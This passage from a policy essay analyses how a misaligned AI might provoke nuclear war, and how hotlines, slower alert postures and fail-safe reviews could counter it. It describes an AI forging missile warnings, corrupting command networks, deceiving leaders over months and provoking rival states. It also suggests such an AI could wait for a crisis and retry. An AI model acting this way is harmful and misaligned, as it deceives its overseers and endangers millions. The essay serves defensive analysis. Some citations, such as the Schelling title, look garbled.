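Sceptics have a good general argument for expecting restraint. Schelling (1960) argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that decisions cause wars, not accidents. In his view, frightened leaders decide quickly because they believe that whoever strikes first will gain an enormous advantage. A country whose weapons can survive an attack does not need to hurry, and a rival that knows this can wait too. Kahn also expected leaders in control of events to draw back from starting a war at a time they had not chosen.

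The case for waiting is even stronger after most cyberattacks. A president has only minutes to respond to a missile warning, but officials can spend a week investigating a disabled satellite or a failed power grid, as long as they do not think it is the first part of a larger attack. Entanglement between nuclear and conventional systems makes waiting harder, because the loss of a warning satellite may make delay feel dangerous.

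A catalytic war is also less likely because it requires several steps. The incident must look hostile, officials must blame the wrong state, their countermeasure must alarm that state, the state must respond in kind, and someone must then decide to use nuclear weapons. If each step had an even chance, the whole sequence would happen about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If a crisis raised each chance to 80 per cent, the figure would be about 33 per cent. An AI could wait for such a crisis, and it could try again if it failed, although each failure would give investigators more evidence that a third party was involved.

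No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, as Johnson acknowledges, and at least two countries have had nuclear weapons for the 77 years since 1949. That rules out a very high risk, but even with a risk of nearly 4 per cent a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 77 years without such a war. There is also little evidence about whether serious attempts would succeed. The 2008 hoax call alarmed Pakistan for a day and went no further, but few third parties are known to have tried anything more serious. Kahn argued that the risk to themselves would deter them. If he was right, fear is part of the reason no such war has happened, and a misaligned AI might not share that fear.

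### Hotlines and a procedure for a suspected rogue AI

In 1960 Schelling asked how the superpowers could reassure each other after an accident or "possible mischief by a third party". Telling the other side that something had happened, and asking it to take no action until the situation was clearer, might stop it from guessing wrongly. In Kahn's example of why this is needed, an American submarine accidentally fires on the United States. Both governments might know that the Soviet Union is innocent, but the Americans might still attack because they cannot be sure the Soviets know that the Americans know this.

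The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, when these could lead to nuclear war. The promise about interference would cover interference by an AI quite well. The United States and China have had more trouble communicating in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

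RAND's players wanted a back channel to China set up for this purpose before a crisis. The channel for AI incidents that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in September 2026 could serve if both sides staffed it around the clock and connected it to the officers who watch for attacks. It would also need its own equipment because, as players in one RAND exercise pointed out, a rogue AI might already have compromised the ordinary telephone network.

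Even over a working hotline, a denial from China should leave American officials 91 per cent sure of its guilt, as before, because a guilty government would deny the attack just as an innocent one would. An action that a guilty government would avoid is much stronger evidence. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an innocent China would let foreign experts examine the computers involved, and a 10 per cent chance that a guilty one would. If China agreed, the odds of its guilt would fall from 10:1 to 1.25:1, a probability of about 56 per cent. Few governments would open military computers to a rival during a crisis, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on something less intrusive, such as letting a neutral laboratory examine copies of the intruder's code.

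States could also abuse a shared procedure. Once governments accept that a rogue AI might be responsible for a cyberattack, any state that launches one can blame an AI. This is a reason to demand evidence from any state that makes this claim, but a weak reason to have no procedure. States can make the same claim without a procedure, and an innocent state would then have no agreed way to prove it was telling the truth.

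Even after both governments accepted that neither had attacked, their forces might be on high alert. Schelling foresaw that each would be afraid to stand down first, since the other would then be in a good position to strike. He proposed that they agree in advance on a schedule for standing down together, with observers to confirm each stage. If an AI had caused the first incident, it could cause another partway through, so the schedule would also have to cover what the two sides would do if that happened.

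## Alert postures and the time to check a warning

Leaders can check a warning of attack by calling the rival state, phoning another command post or waiting for radar data, but each check takes time. How much time they have depends partly on their state's alert posture, which covers when it plans to fire and how ready it keeps its weapons. A state might plan to fire while an attack is still in the air or after the warheads have landed, or it might store its weapons so that nobody could fire them that day. A faked attack can cause a launch only if leaders act before someone discovers that it is fake, so a slower posture makes it harder for a misaligned AI to cause a launch this way.

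### Four postures and some confusing official language

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead explodes. Launch under attack, as Hays uses the term, means waiting for the first nuclear explosions on American or allied territory and then firing while the attack continues. Riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. De-alerting means changing the weapons or procedures so that a launch takes longer, regardless of what the leader wants at the time.

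Officials do not use these terms consistently. Many Americans have used "launch under attack" to mean launching after satellites and radars confirm an attack but before any explosion. The Department of Defense probably meant this when it wrote in 2022 that the United States does not rely on "a launch-under-attack policy". A government that gave up launch on warning might therefore still plan to fire before any explosion, under another name.

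### How many minutes each posture leaves

The table extends the earlier time budget to all the postures. It again allows three minutes for a first assessment and five for launching the silo missiles.

| Posture | Time for judgement, 30-minute flight | Time for judgement, 15-minute flight | Best evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning, satellites only | 22 min | 7 min | Heat from rocket engines |
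| Launch on warning, after radar confirmation | 15 min | 5 min, if a radar sees the missile 5 min after launch | Heat and radar echoes |
| Launch under attack | 27 min until the first explosion, then a few more | 12 min until the first explosion, then a few more | A nuclear explosion |
| Ride-out | Hours at least | Hours at least | The damage itself |
| De-alerted forces | Hours to weeks, depending on the method | Hours to weeks, depending on the method | The damage itself |

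These are again upper limits. If it took five minutes to reach the president by phone and two to brief him, launch on warning based on satellites alone would leave 15 minutes for the longer flight and none for the shorter one.

Launch under attack would save few silo missiles if all the warheads arrived together, because firing takes up to five minutes. It makes more sense in a mixed attack. A submarine's missile might hit Washington at minute 15, ten minutes before the deadline for ordering the silo missiles to launch. That would leave time to act on evidence of a real explosion, but the person giving the order might not be the president.

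Past deceptions and errors suggest roughly how much time is needed to check a warning. Officers took six to eight minutes to dismiss the simulated attack of November 1979, which fits within the longer flight but could take up all the time available in the shorter one. The conference of 3 June 1980 lasted 32 minutes. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 caused alarm for about a day, so only a posture under which launching takes days would have outlasted it.

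Waiting also helps however clever the officers are, because a false warning of a missile attack is believable only until shortly after the warheads are due. If they are due at minute 30 and nothing has exploded by minute 40, the attack was not real or did not work, however many sensors a deceiver has corrupted.

Suppose checks expose half of the remaining accidental errors every five minutes, but only half of the remaining skilled forgeries every hour. After 7 minutes, 38 per cent of the errors and 92 per cent of the forgeries would still look real. After 22 minutes, 5 per cent of the errors and 78 per cent of the forgeries would. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how checks could catch nearly all accidental errors in the time available and still miss most skilled forgeries. Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating would expose most false warnings of both kinds.

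Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look at the original evidence. On 28 February 2026, during the war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. No incoming missile had forced a quick decision, and Agahi cites the strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

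### What the nuclear states do now

The United States keeps about 400 silo missiles ready to fire within minutes. The Department of Defense calls this "day-to-day alert" and rejects the phrase "hair trigger". It argued in its 2022 review that a president would have time to deliberate fully in the most plausible scenarios, and that American forces could withstand a first attack and still respond. But according to Hays, American policy is less settled. Plans contain elements of launch on warning, launch under attack and riding out an attack before responding, and the government deliberately leaves rivals guessing which it would choose.

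Both accounts can be true, since a president can have an option without depending on it. But a quick launch that planners have prepared and crews have practised will also be available during a false alarm.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to emphasize limited nuclear options more and perhaps "damage limitation" less. Damage limitation includes destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, so emphasizing it less would weaken one reason for keeping silo missiles ready to fire quickly. But more limited options might raise the overall risk by giving an adviser with hidden aims more small nuclear strikes to recommend.

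Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. This permits launch on warning but doesn't require it. Putin said in 2018 that Russia would fire only when it was certain that missiles were heading for its territory. Given the doubts about its satellites, Russia might have to rely on its radars for that certainty, and they leave less time than satellites would.

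China seems to be moving towards launching on warning, after decades in which outside analysts believed it kept most warheads apart from their missiles. The Pentagon calls the new capability "early warning counterstrike". According to the latest American assessment, described in Korda (2026), *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can probably confirm the alert. If China's launch procedure took five minutes, its leaders would have about 21 minutes to assess an attack that would arrive in 30 minutes (30 − 4 − 5), and about 6 to assess one that would arrive in 15.

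Evidence of China's intentions is less direct. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, repeats the assessment that these are "very likely intended to support" early warning counterstrike. Korda's team has not been able to confirm from commercial satellite images that the silos are loaded, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. In December 2024 China also fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do to empty its silos before an attack landed.

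China's own account is vaguer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, a Chinese government document refers to improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" but does not confirm the American claim. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) argues that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about its doctrine than its growing number of warheads. That seems right, because China could keep the same number of warheads under either a fast or a slow posture. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that number at roughly 600.

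Korda thinks that, if the Pentagon is right, China's system would work much like the American and Russian ones, which compare two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom doubt that China requires both. It could have both and still let its leaders launch before the second confirmed the warning. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is compatible with that promise only if the warning is true, so a convincing false alarm could lead China to break it unknowingly.

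Britain and France have much less reason to hurry, because neither has silo missiles to lose. Each keeps at least one missile submarine at sea. The British government has said since 1998 that its submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire and that its missiles are not aimed at any country. France dismantled its land-based missiles in the 1990s but still has nuclear-armed aircraft.

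Analysts generally believe that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime and that India long did the same. India now has missile submarines, and it seals some newer missiles in canisters, which is hard to reconcile with separate storage. India, unlike Pakistan, has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A missile fired from one country could reach the other in a few minutes, so launch on warning would leave their leaders almost no time to think.

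### Five ways to slow a launch

The simplest proposal is for a leader to decide not to retaliate until someone has confirmed a nuclear explosion. This requires no physical changes. Planners would revise the president's briefing and staff would practise waiting, which costs very little money, though the country might lose its silo missiles in a real attack. Rivals could not verify the decision, and a president could reverse it at any time. However, most of the benefit does not depend on verification, because if the United States waits, a false alarm in Colorado is less likely to lead to a US strike on Moscow, whether or not Russian leaders believe in the policy.

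A government could go further and remove the option to launch on warning. It would take the quick options out of the black book and stop training for them, so that a frightened president could not easily return to the old plan. Engineers might also build a delay into the launch equipment. That would cost more, and a delay that ended only when a sensor detected an explosion would give an intruder a new sensor to attack. Inspectors could verify the equipment only by examining some of the most secret machinery a state owns.

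Retiring silo-based missiles would remove the main reason for haste. Satellites could observe crews removing the missiles and destroying the silos, as they did under past arms treaties, which makes this by far the easiest of the five proposals to verify. It could also save the United States a great deal of money, since the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that replacing its silo missiles would cost about $141 billion. The military drawback is that an attacker would no longer have to destroy hundreds of silos and could concentrate on a few submarine ports, bomber bases and command centres. Retirement would be harder for China, which has just built three large silo fields.

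Separating warheads from missiles would impose a delay that no order could shorten much. Crews would remove the warheads and drive them to guarded stores, and putting hundreds back could take weeks. Inspectors could check that a silo missile had no warhead, but mobile missiles and submarines are much harder to inspect. The stores would be tempting targets, and each journey would carry some risk of accident or theft. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads across the country by mistake, and nobody noticed they were missing for about a day and a half.

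In a milder version of this for silos, technicians can set a switch inside each silo that blocks ignition, and somebody has to visit the silo to undo it. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took 450 older missiles and all the bombers off alert without waiting for a treaty. Within about a week, also without a treaty, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that roughly 500 Soviet missiles would stand down.

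Countries could keep their submarines at longer notice to fire, as Britain does. A crew might store some launch components separately or stay out of range of its targets. This would cost little, but it would be nearly impossible to verify, because a submarine's safety depends on nobody knowing where it is. If American and Russian submarines stayed far from each other's coasts, both countries would have more time to think. The 15-minute column in the table would largely stop applying, provided that each country believed the other's submarines were keeping their distance.

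### The dispute over haste

Supporters of slower postures rely on three premises:

1. Enough submarines would survive any first strike to do terrible damage in return.
2. Someone with authority would survive, and an order could reach the submarines.
3. Rivals know both of these things.

If all three are true, a country that loses its silo missiles can still retaliate, so a rival gains little by striking first. Firing them early would then risk starting a war over a false alarm to save weapons the country does not need.

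Opponents start with different premises:

1. Forces that cannot fire quickly are easier to destroy.
2. In a serious crisis, both sides would hurry to put their forces back on alert.
3. The side that finished first might be tempted to strike while the other was unprepared.

Some critics of de-alerting conclude that it would make calm periods slightly safer and crises much more dangerous. The Department of Defense argued similarly in 2022 that further de-alerting its silo missiles could give an adversary more reason to attack, or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure.

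This argument is strongest against storing warheads apart from their missiles. A state that put the warheads back would alarm its rival, which would probably see the trucks carrying them in satellite images. The argument hardly applies to a president who decides to wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating, because the missiles stay ready to launch. Both sides of the debate sometimes mistakenly treat the two proposals as one.

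Supporters also reply that winning a race to re-alert would gain a country little if the loser still had submarines at sea. The Department of Defense's description of its silo missiles supports this argument. Each missile usually carries one warhead, and planners commonly assume that an attacker would need two to be confident of destroying a silo. The attacker would therefore use up two warheads for each one it destroyed. Destroying all 400 missiles would take about 800 warheads, which is more than China has and about half of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed Russia to deploy until 2026.

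Opponents can reply that submarines may not stay hidden. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale imagines the United States or China using AI in the mid-2030s to make surveillance satellites, precise weapons and missile defences far cheaper. In a surprise attack in peacetime, the rival's only forces in unknown locations would be a few submarines at sea. A country with a large enough lead in AI, pimpale argues, might find them, destroy everything else and shoot down any missiles its rival managed to fire.

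If that happened, the first premise of the case for waiting would fail. But the scenario gives little support to launch on warning either. In it, weapons reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders need more than 15 to assess an attack and order a response, so the silo missiles would be destroyed before anyone could fire them. The scenario also depends on enormous defences, including about 100,000 interceptors in space. The United States now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success by pimpale's figures. If each aimed at a different warhead, they would stop about 24, while one modern Russian submarine can carry around 90.

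Governments may act on this fear long before it is justified. Su, Wan and colleagues warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that a state worried about losing its ability to retaliate because of AI may adopt launch on warning or launch under attack. Either posture would leave less time to catch a deception than riding out an attack before retaliating.

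De-alerting reduces the risk of accidental war but could raise the risk of a deliberate attack in a crisis. Suppose launch on warning creates a one in 1,000 chance each year of a war caused by a false warning, and a crisis serious enough for re-alerting comes once every ten years. The chance of such a war is then about one in 100 over the ten years between crises. Giving up launch on warning would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of a deliberate attack by more than one percentage point in each crisis.

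Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, which is partly why the argument has gone on for decades. An AI able to forge warnings would strengthen the case for waiting, because it would make false warnings more likely. If it made them five times as likely, the break-even point would rise from one percentage point to five. An AI able to provoke crises would weaken the case for waiting, at least for forms of de-alerting that states would reverse in a crisis.

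### How each posture performs against the four routes

| Posture | Corrupted warning | Intrusion into command networks | Steering or deceiving leaders | Provoked war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Weakest, with only minutes to expose a forgery | False status reports add to the pressure to fire | A lie may need to last only 20 minutes | A frightened rival may mistake precautions for an attack |
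| Launch under attack | A false attack fails if nothing explodes | False reports of explosions become dangerous | Lies about an attack in progress fail, but lies about a rival's plans may not | Little help once a real weapon has exploded |
| Ride-out | Strong, and suppressing a real warning achieves less | Cutting links matters more than before | More time to consult others, but slow persuasion still works | Less pressure to fire first, though the quarrel remains |
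| De-alerting | Strong, because a launch takes hours or days | A false order to re-alert could frighten a rival | A misled leader has time to change his mind | Helpful in calm periods, but re-alerting can escalate a crisis |

Extra time helps most against corrupted warning, because within half an hour it becomes clear whether the attack is real. But if an AI has spent months persuading a leader that a rival is planning war, he could wait a week and still believe it, and more advice from the same AI during that week might make him more certain.

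Launch on warning, launch under attack and ride-out are all ways of responding to an attack, so none of them stops a president from ordering a first strike because he believes an attack is coming tomorrow. An AI that wanted nuclear use could create that belief instead of faking missiles in flight. Only de-alerting would slow such an order, and only if it covered every weapon the president could use, including those on submarines.

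If an AI deceives a rival state into attacking, the attack is real, and waiting for the first explosion would only confirm it. A slower alert posture is more useful before the attack, when each government is trying to decide whether the other's preparations are defensive. A state that can safely wait has less reason to treat a missile leaving its garrison as the start of an attack.

### The cost of depending on communications

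A country that plans to ride out an attack must be able to give orders afterwards. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can trail long antennas to send very low frequency signals to submerged submarines, and some can also send launch commands to the silo missiles. But Hays points out that these aircraft and the larger airborne command posts depend on air bases, refuelling and safe airspace, all of which could be in short supply after a nuclear attack.

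Leaders who feared losing contact with their forces might arrange for someone else to fire if communications failed, as the Soviet Union did. Britain's letters of last resort to its submarine captains deal with the same problem. A captain would open the letter only after deciding that the government was gone, and one sign of this is reportedly that BBC radio has stopped broadcasting.

Under such an arrangement, commanders treat silence as evidence of an attack. Faking this silence across every military channel and a national broadcaster would be extremely difficult, and British captains would have days to look for other explanations. A state that allowed local commanders to act after an hour of silence would be much easier to fool. It would have replaced the danger of acting on a false warning with a similar danger of acting on a false silence.

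Waiting for explosions before retaliating also makes the sensors that detect them more important. Corruption of these sensors would probably be easier to discover than corruption of a missile warning, because people can phone a city that was reportedly hit. But officers would need a way to make that call if ordinary telephone lines had failed. A government that adopted a slower posture would therefore have to put some of the money it saved on missiles into communications that can survive an attack.

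### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can look for such weaknesses without changing their alert posture or negotiating with anyone. In 1990 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered an independent fail-safe review after pressure from Senator Sam Nunn. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led the review, which finished in 1992. One later result was a coded lock on American missile submarines, whose crews had previously been able to launch without a code from outside.

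Congress ordered another independent review in the defence act for fiscal 2022. The Department of Defense confirmed that the review would cover the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, the command system and the systems that assess warnings. Congress passed the act in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few people expected analysts to read summaries written by language models.

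In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Nunn co-founded, published Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. The article calls for new fail-safe reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed country. It defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams, like Kimball, thinks that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but she thinks both assumptions may no longer hold.

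Finding people to carry out a review may be difficult. The Nuclear Threat Initiative observes that most builders of frontier AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A useful review would need experts in both fields, with access to the command system and the intelligence networks that feed it. It would also need to test for deliberate deception, which counting a model's ordinary mistakes would not reveal.

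A fail-safe review has a great practical advantage over most de-alerting proposals, because a government can carry it out alone and keep the findings secret, and rivals would benefit without having to verify it. Its weakness is that it is slow compared with AI progress. Thirty years passed between the end of Kirkpatrick's review and the Pentagon's promise of another, whereas METR estimates that the length of software task AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. By the end of a year-long review, the military might already have replaced the models examined, so the most useful result would probably be a rule for testing each new model before anyone relied on it.
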